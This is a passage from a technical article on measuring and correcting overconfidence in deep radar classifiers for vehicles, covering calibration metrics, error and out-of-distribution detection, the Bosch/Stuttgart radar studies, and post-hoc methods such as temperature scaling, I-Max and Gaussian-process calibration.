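The log-likelihood reacts much more strongly than the Brier score to extreme probabilities. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the log penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the squared error for that class only rises from 0.980 to 1.000. At a probability of zero, the log penalty is infinite. This suits applications where the classifier must never give a pedestrian a probability of zero, but Lane warns that a few wrong labels can have a large effect on the average. Radar labels can be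 wrong, for example, when a delay between camera and radar attaches a label to the wrong echo.

### The probabilities of less likely classes

The usual ECE uses only the confidence in the predicted class, but a braking rule may depend on the much smaller probability of another class. Suppose a network gives 1,000 objects the same output: car 0.90, barrier 0.095 and pedestrian 0.005. If 900 are cars, 50 are barriers and 50 are pedestrians, the ECE is zero, because the network predicts "car" with confidence 0.90 and is right 90% of the time. But the pedestrian probability is ten times too low, so a vehicle that brakes when this probability exceeds about 0.01 would fail to brake.

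Class-wise calibration checks every class separately. For each class k, the tester groups all the objects by the probability they received for k, and compares the mean of that probability with the share that really belonged to k. Averaging the weighted gaps over the K classes gives the class-wise ECE:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) · Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) · |frequency(b, k) − probability(b, k)|.

In the example, the gaps are 0 for cars, 0.045 for barriers and 0.045 for pedestrians, so the average is 0.03. Adding four well-calibrated classes would lower the average to about 0.013, so an engineer concerned with braking should look at the pedestrian gap on its own. The width of the groups also matters, because with ten equal-width groups, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1 and mixes objects far below the threshold with others well above it.

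Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. If 1,000 objects each receive a pedestrian probability of 0.005, the expected number of pedestrians is 5 if that estimate is right and 10 if the true rate is 0.01. Chance typically moves these counts by two or three, so the test would often be inconclusive. With 10,000 objects, the expected counts are 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart.

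A good result for the top class does not imply a good result for the others. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work in which one correction method did better than another on the top class but worse when every class was checked separately. The top-class figure can also hide differences between predicted classes. If half the answers given with 0.90 confidence are "car" and right 97% of the time, and half are "bicycle" and right 83% of the time, the average accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence exactly. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes checking the answers for each predicted class separately, because a user sees both the class and the confidence.

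The strictest requirement is that the whole list of probabilities be right at once, which Silva Filho and colleagues call multiclass calibration. Lane notes that it could matter in safety-critical uses, where an unlikely class may have severe consequences, but considers it impractical to measure by grouping. Seven probabilities can combine in so many ways that most groups would be empty.

### Do wrong answers get lower confidence?

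Patel and colleagues report confidence on errors, which is the mean confidence of the wrong predictions. They abbreviate mean maximal confidence as MMC, so result tables list this quantity as MMC-incorrect. In the worked example, 90 of the 270 errors have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 180 have 0.60, so the confidence on errors is 0.72. The mean confidence of the correct predictions is 0.84.

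This measure can fall without the classifier getting any better at separating errors from correct answers. For example, correcting the two confidences to 0.85 and 0.55 lowers the mean confidence on errors to 0.65, but it also lowers the mean for correct answers to 0.76. Zero is not a sensible target either, because even a calibrated network is wrong in 15% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.85.

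Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, make the related criticism that ECE itself averages right and wrong answers within each group. The higher group in the example contains 510 right answers and 90 wrong ones, all with the same confidence. Correcting that confidence makes the group calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate the 90 wrong answers from the right ones.

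AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the separation directly. The curve plots the share of errors detected against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. In the example, the error has lower confidence in 47% of such pairs and equal confidence in 43%, so the AUROC is 0.47 + 0.43/2, or about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for the constant answer.

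Correcting the confidences to 0.85 and 0.55 leaves the AUROC at 0.68. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that no strictly increasing change to the scores can alter the AUROC, so it contains no information about calibration. Higher accuracy doesn't by itself raise the AUROC either, since the formula only compares errors with correct answers.

The risk-coverage curve shows an engineer who plans to reject doubtful cases how many errors will remain and how many cases the system will still answer. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Answering only the 600 cases with the higher confidence gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 15%. Adding a random half of the other 400 raises coverage to 80% and risk to 22.5%, and answering everything gives a risk of 27%. Rejecting cases at random would leave the risk at about 27% throughout.

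*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better risk-coverage curve if and only if it has the better receiver operating characteristic curve. The risk-coverage curve has the practical advantage of showing how much work rejection creates for a person or another sensor. A designer can also use it to find the highest coverage that keeps the risk below a chosen limit.

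Papers often reduce the curve to its area, AURC, where lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes it by accepting cases one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and averaging the error rates after each step. This gives great weight to the first few cases. In a test of 1,000 objects, an error in first place adds more than three times as much to the area as an error in hundredth place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes a version without this distortion:

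AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy and the AUROC is the one for detecting errors. The example scores 0.099, and the constant answer 0.135. Unlike AUROC alone, this figure improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

### Do unfamiliar objects stand out?

A calibration test is a poor check of how a network handles objects from classes it wasn't trained on, because a realistic test set contains few or none. If one object in 1,000 is unknown and the network gives all such objects a confidence of 0.99, the ECE rises by at most 0.001. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods, four of them based on neural networks, on artificial two-class data. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the neural methods gave consistently higher uncertainty far from the training data. The study used only three datasets,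 and Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising from them.

Testers therefore mix familiar and unknown objects and check whether a score, such as low confidence, separates them. They can again use AUROC, with unknown objects instead of errors as the positive cases. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that the calculation is otherwise identical. If a detector flags a faint stop sign that the network has mistaken for a bicycle, it has caught an error, but the test for unknown objects counts a false alarm because stop signs are a trained class.

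AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Papers therefore also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), which is the share of familiar objects flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown ones. Suppose 90% of unknown objects score higher than every familiar object, while the other 10%, perhaps distant ones with one weak peak, have the same spread of scores as familiar objects. The AUROC is 0.95, but the FPR95 is 50%, because the detector must catch half of the difficult objects to reach 95%, and a threshold low enough to do that also flags half of all familiar objects.

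Some papers define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of unknown objects accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes both. Under the reversed definition, the detector in the example has an FPR95 of 9.5%, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses.

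AUROC and FPR95 often favour the same detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, found this for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. But neither measure shows whether a threshold will be easy to set. If every familiar object scores 0.500 and every unknown one scores 0.501, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a tiny drift in the scores would make any fixed threshold unreliable. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes a metric that penalises such poor separation.

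### When unknown objects are rare

Suppose one object in 1,000 on the road is unknown, and a detector flags 95% of unknown objects and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 objects, it flags 95 of the 100 unknown ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged objects, or about 2%, are unknown.

On a test set that is half unknown objects, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC do not depend on the mix, so they would be the same in both settings. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can overstate performance when unknown inputs are rare, and favors the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of unknown objects caught. That curve depends on the mix, so it reflects performance on the road only if the tester uses a realistic share of unknown objects or adjusts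 the curve to match one. If nobody knows that share in advance, the tester can calculate the curve for several plausible values.

In the road example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Cybersecurity has had the same difficulty for decades because attacks are rare among ordinary network events. Erbacher (2022) reports in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%.

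The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If the car only checks the object with another sensor, 50 false alarms for each real one may be tolerable, but not if the car brakes hard each time. The rate per object also understates how often false alarms occur, because a radar measures each object many times. At one measurement every 57 ms, a 5% false-alarm rate produces nearly one false alarm per second for every familiar object in view. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove only some of them, because successive measurements of one object are not independent.

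## How overconfident are deep radar classifiers?

In the 2021 *Investigation* study, a team from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart applied several of these tests to networks that classify radar spectra. In an unfamiliar scene, the networks were wrong about two times in five, and their wrong answers had a mean confidence of 0.85. Patel and colleagues describe the study as the first to examine how reliable deep networks' confidence is when they classify objects from radar.

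### Seven stationary objects and ten networks

The seven classes were a car, a construction barrier, a motorbike, a baby carriage, a bicycle, a pedestrian and a stop sign. Only the test vehicle moved in either scene, so the networks had no micro-Doppler signatures to use. The team used the same radar and the same method of cutting out a region around each object as in its 2019 experiment.

The team drove several patterns through the first scene, repeating each one. It kept one repetition for validation and another for testing, and trained on the rest. This gave 192,186 spectra for training, 2,446 for validation and 22,954 for testing, all of objects within 30 m. The second scene, used only for testing, added 33,895 spectra. At one measurement every 57 ms, the training set is equivalent to about three hours of measuring a single object, and the second scene to about half an hour.

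The network had the same general layout as the 2019 network but half as many filters, with 16, 32 and 64 in its three convolutional layers. Patel and colleagues trained it ten times from different random starting values and selected models by validation accuracy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the uncorrected results over the ten networks.

| | Familiar scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|
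| Accuracy | 81.67% ± 0.22 | 59.40% ± 1.03 |
| ECE | 0.117 ± 0.04 | 0.307 ± 0.04 |
| Confidence on errors | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |

The networks were overconfident in both scenes. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every group of predictions, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, mean confidence was about 0.93 in the familiar scene and 0.90 in the new one, so it fell by 3 percentage points while accuracy fell by 22. A mean confidence of 0.90 corresponds to about 10 errors in every 100 predictions, but the networks made 41 in the new scene.

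Because no confidence can exceed 1, a mean of 0.85 implies that at least half of the errors had a confidence above 0.7, so a rule that rejected every answer below 0.7 would still have accepted them. Confidence did carry some information, since the same arithmetic gives correct answers a mean of about 0.96 in the familiar scene and 0.94 in the new one, which is 0.14 and 0.09 higher than the errors.

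In the familiar scene, the ten networks had almost the same accuracy, but the standard deviation of their ECE was about a third of its mean, so choosing the most accurate network would not reliably have found the best calibrated one. The standard deviations reflect only the random starting values. The study had a single new scene, so it could not measure how much the results would vary from one street to another.

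### Distorted signals and untrained objects

Several things changed at once between the two scenes, so the team also distorted the spectra artificially, using seven kinds of corruption, including speckle noise, at three levels of severity. Average accuracy across the seven kinds was 75.85% at the mildest level, 51.31% at the middle one and 37.33% at the most severe. Mean confidence hardly fell, so the ECE rose with each level. A network with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 37% has an ECE of at least 0.53.

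Patel and colleagues chose corruptions that a real system might encounter, but they acknowledge that their versions do not accurately simulate real ones. The accuracy figures therefore don't predict the effect of rain or interference from another radar. The test does show that confidence can stay high as the input gets steadily worse, even when nothing else about the scene changes.

In the last test, the networks received spectra of the five untrained objects, which included sandbags and concrete blocks. They gave very high confidences instead of the ideal even split of 0.14 per class. The networks were clearly overconfident, but a confidence threshold might still have detected the unknown objects. For example, a mean confidence of 0.85 would be far too high for a sandbag but still lower than the 0.96 that correct answers received. The study did not calculate an AUROC for unknown objects,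 so it does not show how well a threshold would have separated them from known ones. Correcting the outputs after training reduced the confidence in all of these tests, though the networks remained overconfident in the new scene.

### Why training rewards ever larger logits

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the negative log-likelihood. Each training spectrum has a hard label, which assigns a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, so its loss is −ln p_true, where p_true is the network's predicted probability for the true class. The loss is zero only when p_true is 1, which softmax cannot produce from finite logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of that class and y_k is its label value. Training therefore continues to raise the true class's logit and lower the others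 even when p_true is 0.99.

Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly but only 80% of new ones, and its top logit always exceeds the other by the same amount d. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−d), and its loss is ln(1 + e^−d) for a correct answer and ln(1 + e^d) for a wrong one.

| Lead of the top logit | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
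| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.60 |

Only the first row is calibrated on new data, but training moves the network toward the lower rows because their training loss is lower. Accuracy on new data is 80% in every row, so a team that selects networks by validation accuracy, as Patel and colleagues did, can't see from it that the logits have grown too large, but could see this from validation loss.

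Patel and colleagues blame hard labels in particular, because training on them penalises any doubt about an echo, however faint it is. The network's capacity to memorise its training data also matters. If 100 identical peaks came from 60 stop signs and 40 pedestrians, hard labels would do no harm, because the loss would be lowest when the network gave a stop sign a probability of 0.6. But real recordings are never quite identical, so a network with enough weights can learn the noise in each one and label all 100 correctly. The network in the *Investigation* study was small by current standards, but its layout implies between one and two million weights, depending on how the filters treat the edges of the image. That is at least five for every training spectrum. Because overconfidence depends on both the labels and the capacity to memorise, softer labels can help even when the network stays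 the same size.

### Growing certainty far from the training data

A second cause of overconfidence is the network's activation function. Most of these networks, including the one from 2019, use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network can assign almost full confidence to its predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data.

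The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the same units are active, so every logit is a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it moves along a straight line away from the origin and eventually enters a region it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, the difference between any two logits changes linearly with α. If that difference is 2α in a two-class network, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 1, 0.98 at α = 2 and 0.9997 at α = 4.

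The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. If all the logits are divided by a constant, the confidence still approaches 1, but farther out. The result depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs near a stored example, and the output approaches equal probabilities for all classes as the input moves away from all the stored examples.

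How much of this applies to radar is less certain. Arbitrarily high confidence requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Radar spectra have a much wider range of values. The 2019 network by Patel and colleagues took spectra on a linear scale, where halving an object's distance multiplies the returned power by 16. A large metal object close to the car could therefore produce values well above those in the training set. However, the receiver limits how large these values can get, so α cannot grow forever.

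The theorem also doesn't cover weak echoes. The weak echo from a sandbag or a distant stop sign moves the input towards zero, where the logits settle at fixed values instead of growing. The theorem can therefore help explain undue confidence in unusually strong echoes, but networks' confidence in faint ones must have another cause, such as the training labels. Neither cause is specific to radar. Patel's doctoral thesis, *Improving automotive radar spectra object classification using deep learning* (2022), describes overconfidence as a problem for deep classifiers on every type of data.

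### When test frames are near copies of training frames

A careless test can make an overconfident network look well calibrated. In the *Investigation* study, Patel and colleagues warn against randomly splitting the frames (single measurements) from a drive between training and testing. If a fifth of the frames go into the test set, about 4% (0.2²) of test frames will have both neighbours there too. The other 96% will have at least one nearly identical neighbour in the training set, recorded 57 ms earlier or later.

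A network that has memorised its training spectra will classify such test frames correctly and with high confidence. If its confidence is 0.99 and it is right 99% of the time, its ECE is close to zero. That score is accurate for the test set but does not measure calibration on a new street, where the memorised details no longer help and the confidence may stay at 0.99. Any correction learned from a validation set with the same flaw would barely change the outputs.

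Patel and colleagues avoided this by keeping whole repetitions together. Their familiar test set was still easy, since it contained the same bicycle in the same place, seen from the same driving patterns. The ECE was 0.117 on that set and 0.307 in the new scene, which suggests roughly how much miscalibration even a careful split within one scene can miss. The study did not report results for a random split of frames, so it does not show how much lower the ECE would have been with one.

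Results on SAR images suggest how large the effect can be. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used ATRNet-STAR, a public set of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. The dataset's standard split assigns images at random, so near-duplicate images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles can appear in both the training and test sets. Another official split separates images by scene. A modern network trained on two simple scenes under that split correctly classified 96.8% of held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images from the other three, which are more cluttered.

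Part of the high score came from the ground around the vehicle. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images with the vehicle blanked out, its accuracy was still 75.6% in the training scenes, but only 6.9% in the new ones. On MSTAR, an older public set of ten military vehicles, a network reached 73.3% accuracy using only a 16-pixel-wide frame of background. But background was not the main reason for the drop between scenes. Accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% for a network given only the vehicle, so removing the background recovered only 8 points.

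These results measure accuracy, not confidence, but they matter for calibration. A network that classifies 97% of its validation images correctly can report a confidence of 0.97 and look perfectly calibrated. If its confidence stayed at 0.97 in the new scenes, it would exceed the network's accuracy by 0.74.

### A second measurement by the same team

The *Investigation* figures come from one sensor, staged scenes and a handful of objects. Later in 2021, Patel and colleagues repeated the measurement for their *Improving* paper with the same network layout and training procedure. They extended the range from 30 m to 43 m and added a third scene, in which the car only drove straight towards the objects. The two test sets contained 49,726 and 355,544 spectra.

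| Test recordings | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scene, up to 30 m | 59.40% | 0.307 | 0.85 |
| Second scene, up to 43 m | 52.50% | 0.227 | 0.67 |
| Third scene, up to 43 m | 57.05% | 0.191 | 0.67 |

The networks were overconfident again, but by less, although the longer range made the task harder. Their confidence on errors fell from 0.85 to 0.67, a drop of more than twice the standard deviation among the first ten networks, so the random starting values are unlikely to explain it. The added training data may explain it, because faint echoes from beyond 30 m look alike and carry conflicting labels, which would lower a network's confidence, but the team did not test this. The calibration error changed by a quarter or more even though the same team used the same type of network. Networks for a different radar will probably be overconfident too, but an engineer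 cannot assume an ECE of 0.3.

Over the longer range, both accuracy and calibration worsened with distance, and the networks still gave more than 50% confidence to their wrong answers about distant objects. When spectra from the second scene were corrupted, accuracy again fell while mean confidence stayed roughly constant. Accuracy was 50.1%, 33.2% and 23.8% at the three severities, the last of which is not far above the 14% expected from guessing.

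### Larger networks and public data

None of the later measurements described here repeats the test with a larger network on automotive spectra. The most similar one uses recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China, which other researchers can obtain. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a residual network (ResNet), a widely used deep design, to distinguish buoys and ships from sea echoes. The data comprise 71 recordings of 65.5 seconds each, made over four days in November 2022 in sea states 2 to 5. The team trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70.

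Zang and colleagues measured the gap between each detector's mean confidence and its accuracy on each recording. They grouped the recordings into bands by the detector's true error rate and weighted the bands equally. The gap averaged 32 percentage points when the detector only had to separate targets from sea, and 38 points with five classes, one of which was a simulated target. Mean confidence was mostly too high, especially on the recordings where the detector made the most errors. The ECE can never be smaller than this gap, so the ECE averaged in the same way must have been at least 0.32.

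That is similar to the 0.307 from Patel's new scene, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The average weights every recording equally, so a few recordings with very poor results may have pushed it well above the typical difference. Each detector also learned from only 40% of a single recording, which is an unusually narrow training set. A detector intended for use at sea would be trained on more than one hour of weather.

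Zang and colleagues found that the share of predictions in each class often shows errors that the confidence scores do not. If 10% of the radar cells contain a target and a detector reports targets in 30% of them, it must be wrong in at least 20% of cells, however confident it is. An estimate based on this came within 2 to 6 points of the true error rate on the same balanced average. It assumes that each class is as common as it was in training, and it can miss errors that leave the totals unchanged, such as when a detector mistakes equal numbers of buoys for ships and ships for buoys. It estimates the error rate for a whole recording but does not improve the probability for any single echo.

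For micro-Doppler signatures, there is evidence of confident mistakes but no ECE figure. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, trained two convolutional networks on a public set of 1,752 recordings of six human activities. The networks were 86% and 89% accurate. The team then shifted the frequencies in the signature of a person picking up an object, as if adding a constant speed to the whole movement. Both networks became highly confident that the person was walking, although the pattern was otherwise unchanged.

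Czerkawski and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to recognise walking by overall speed instead of limb movement. They note that such a network could fail on a person walking on a treadmill, who has no overall speed. Small shifts in time also caused errors. At the worst shift within a range of 20 steps, each of about 4 to 8 ms, accuracy fell to 76% and 77%. For one recording, some of these shifts made "sitting down" more probable than the correct answer.

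In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested calibration directly on MSTAR, a public SAR dataset. They drew reliability diagrams for networks trained on its images, and reduced the training set in stages to 10% of its size to simulate a larger distribution shift. They aimed to compare ways of correcting the networks' confidence, and two of the three standard methods improved the raw outputs little or made them worse.

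## Can confidence be corrected after training?

Post-hoc calibration can often remove much of a network's overconfidence without changing its weights. It adds a small function that converts the network's outputs into more accurate probabilities. Svenningsson's study used logistic and isotonic corrections of this kind, but it had only two classes, and a car's radar classifier usually has more.

To fit the function, an engineer runs the trained network on held-out spectra (labelled recordings not used in training) and compares its outputs with the labels. Training spectra are unsuitable because a network that has memorised them can look well calibrated on them.

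### Temperature scaling

The simplest method for several classes is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

The three-class network described earlier had logits of 4, 2 and 0 for car, bicycle and stop sign. Dividing them by a temperature of T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0. The probability of a car falls from 0.87 to 0.67, while the probabilities of a bicycle and a stop sign rise from 0.12 to 0.24 and from 0.02 to 0.09. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence.

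Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number T, which keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that no other linear correction of the logits has this property. They also show that the method works when a sensor outputs only probabilities, because raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result.

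T is usually chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the held-out data. Minimising the same loss during training drives the logits up, but T is a single number and cannot be fitted to thousands of individual labels. In the earlier two-class example, where the top logit led by 4 and 80% of new predictions were right, the loss is lowest at T = 2.9, which reduces the confidence from 0.98 to 0.80. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which made temperature scaling standard, describes it as the fastest of the methods compared and often the most effective.

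Fitting the temperature T requires held-out data on which the network makes some errors. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so fitting T pushes confidence towards 1. This could happen when held-out radar frames are nearly identical to training frames. One safeguard is to keep T at or above 1.

Temperature scaling does little to separate wrong answers from right ones. With two classes it preserves the order of the confidences, so a system that passes its least certain cases to a person will pass on the same cases as before, as *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) points out. With more classes the order can change. Suppose one echo has logits of 1 and 0 for two classes and very low logits for the other five, and another has a logit of 3 for one class and 0 for the other six. Their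 confidences are 0.73 and 0.77, but with T = 2 they become 0.62 and 0.43. The new order is better only if the second answer was more likely to be wrong.

### I-Max

A single temperature cannot correct a network whose confidence is too high at 0.95 but accurate at 0.6. Binning can, because it sorts the outputs into groups and corrects each group separately. It replaces every output in a group with the share of that group's held-out members that belonged to the class. But if an object's two most likely classes fall into the same group, they receive the same probability and can no longer be ranked.

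Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, designed a method called I-Max to limit this loss. It treats each class as a yes-or-no question and converts the class's probability q into log-odds, λ = ln(q/(1 − q)). For the car at 0.87, λ is about 1.9. I-Max then divides the log-odds scale into a fixed number of groups, for example 15. It places the boundaries so that the group number m contains as much information as possible about the yes-or-no label y:

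I(y; m) = H(m) − H(m | y).

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The first term is highest when all groups contain the same number of examples, which leaves enough in each to estimate a frequency. The second term is low when objects with the same label fall into only a few groups.

I-Max finds the boundaries by repeating two steps. It calculates the mean of the network's probabilities in each group, then moves each boundary to the point where the means on either side have the same expected log penalty. Between groups with means of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the boundary goes to a probability of 0.39. Moving the boundaries changes the means, so I-Max repeats the steps until the boundaries settle. These steps use the network's probabilities, and the held-out labels determine only the final value for each group. If 140 of the 200 held-out outputs in the group around 1.9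 belonged to the class, the group's new probability is 0.70.

Boundary placement matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, groups of equal size cut one network's accuracy from 80.3% to 7.8%. Nearly all the boundaries fell among outputs that clearly ruled a class out, so the highest-scoring classes often shared a group. I-Max reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Because a rare class has few positive examples, Patel and colleagues also pooled the outputs for similar classes and fitted one set of groups to all of them. Pooling seven classes would give 17,122 outputs from 2,446 spectra.

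The new probabilities are calculated separately for each class, so they may not sum to one. If a group has no held-out examples of a class, the method gives that class a probability of exactly 0 in that group, which is dangerous if the class is "pedestrian". A variant avoids exact zeros by giving each group an average of smoothly corrected probabilities instead of a raw frequency.

### The Gaussian process method

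Temperature scaling applies the straight line z/T to every logit. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, replace the line with a curve g that can bend to fit the held-out data:

p_k = exp(g(z_k)) / (exp(g(z_1)) + … + exp(g(z_K))).

The method uses the same curve for all classes and models it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves whose values at nearby points tend to be similar. Before fitting, the average curve is g(z) = z, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. The held-out labels then make some curves more plausible than others. An exact calculation would be too slow, so the method approximates the result from the curve's values at ten points. The plausible curves differ more from each other where there are fewer held-out logits.

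For a new echo, the method calculates the mean and variance of g at each logit. It then draws 100 random sets of values, applies softmax to each set and averages the resulting probabilities. This lowers the confidence wherever the curve is uncertain. In a two-class network, a lead of exactly 2 for the top class gives a confidence of 0.88, but if the lead has a standard deviation of 2, the average confidence is about 0.78. But far beyond the held-out logits, the mean curve returns to g(z) = z and the spread stops growing, so an echo strong enough to produce a huge lead would still receive a confidence near 1.

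The predicted class stays the same if g is increasing everywhere. Wenger and colleagues' method does not force g to increase, but they saw little effect on accuracy. With 1,000 held-out images, the method had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on most of the large image networks they tested.

Flexible corrections can also be unreliable when data are scarce. Lee and Kim compared temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Bayesian binning into quantiles, which averages over many possible groupings, on the MSTAR radar images and found temperature scaling the most reliable. With a tenth of the data, Bayesian binning had an ECE of 0.30 under one setting of its prior assumptions and 0.06 under another. They did not test I-Max or Wenger's method.

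### Corrected results on radar spectra

In their 2021 *Investigation* study, Patel and colleagues applied temperature scaling, I-Max and the Gaussian process method to their ten radar networks. They fitted the corrections on the 2,446 validation spectra from the first scene. The table gives the means over the ten networks.

| Correction | ECE, familiar scene | ECE, new scene | Confidence on errors, familiar scene | Confidence on errors, new scene | Time (microseconds) |
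|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.82 | 0.85 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| I-Max | 0.011 | 0.155 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.134 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 35.3 |

In the familiar scene, I-Max and the Gaussian process removed most of the calibration error and most of the variation in ECE between the ten networks, which had a standard deviation of 0.04 before correction. Temperature scaling left that variation unchanged. No correction changed the mean accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points. Several members of the team had designed I-Max, but their results do not clearly favour it, since the Gaussian process did slightly better in the new scene.

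Confidence on errors never fell below 0.59. Even a calibrated network makes some errors at that level, so comparing errors with correct answers is more useful. If the networks were still overconfident in every group, correct answers in the new scene had a mean confidence of about 0.80 after the Gaussian process correction, compared with 0.62 for errors. This gap of 0.18 is twice the gap before correction. However, a correction can widen the gap without helping a threshold catch more errors, and the study does not report the AUROC, which would show whether this one helped.

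### Is the Gaussian process too slow for a car?

Patel and colleagues prefer I-Max for vehicles because the Gaussian process "involves multiple stochastic forward passes", which they say rules out real-time use, but their own timings suggest otherwise. If those timings are per spectrum, the Gaussian process takes 35.3 microseconds, which is 47 times as long as temperature scaling but only 0.06% of the 57 ms between radar measurements. Correcting the confidences for fifty objects would take 1.8 ms.

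The repeated passes also take less computation than the phrase suggests, because Wenger's method runs the whole network once instead of 100 times and repeats only the random draws of g. For seven classes, each draw is seven numbers. On a desktop computer with 12 processor cores and a graphics card, Wenger and colleagues corrected 9,000 predictions with ten classes in 0.26 seconds, or 29 microseconds each. Using the mean of g instead of random draws reduced this to 16 microseconds, with practically no effect on the ECE. The mean is a fixed curve of one variable, so a car's processor could store it as a table.

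Patel's claim might still hold on weaker hardware. The radar study does not name its processor, and an average over thousands of predictions, like Wenger's, can obscure the fixed time needed to process a single echo. On a chip 100 times slower, fifty objects would take about 180 ms, three times the interval between measurements. Even then, an engineer could use the Gaussian process only during fitting, to set the values of the I-Max groups. In their 2020 paper, Patel and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.012 for this combination on ImageNet, compared with 0.020 for I-Max alone and 0.019 for the Gaussian process alone.

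### Why the correction falls short in a new scene

The Gaussian process reduced ECE by 84% in the familiar scene but only 56% in the new one. The absolute reduction was larger in the new scene (0.173 compared with 0.098), but the initial ECE was also much higher there.

Each correction is a fixed function of the network's output, fitted to 2,446 spectra, all from the first scene. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.95 were right 85% of the time in that scene, so the correction turns 0.95 into 0.85. If such answers are right only 65% of the time on a new street, the correction still turns 0.95 into 0.85. The uncorrected networks' confidence barely fell between the scenes, so a correction that suited the first scene was likely to leave confidence too high in the second.

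The team had also used the same 2,446 spectra to select the most accurate version of each network. This may have made the held-out accuracy look slightly too good and the corrections slightly too weak.

### No fixed correction suits every change

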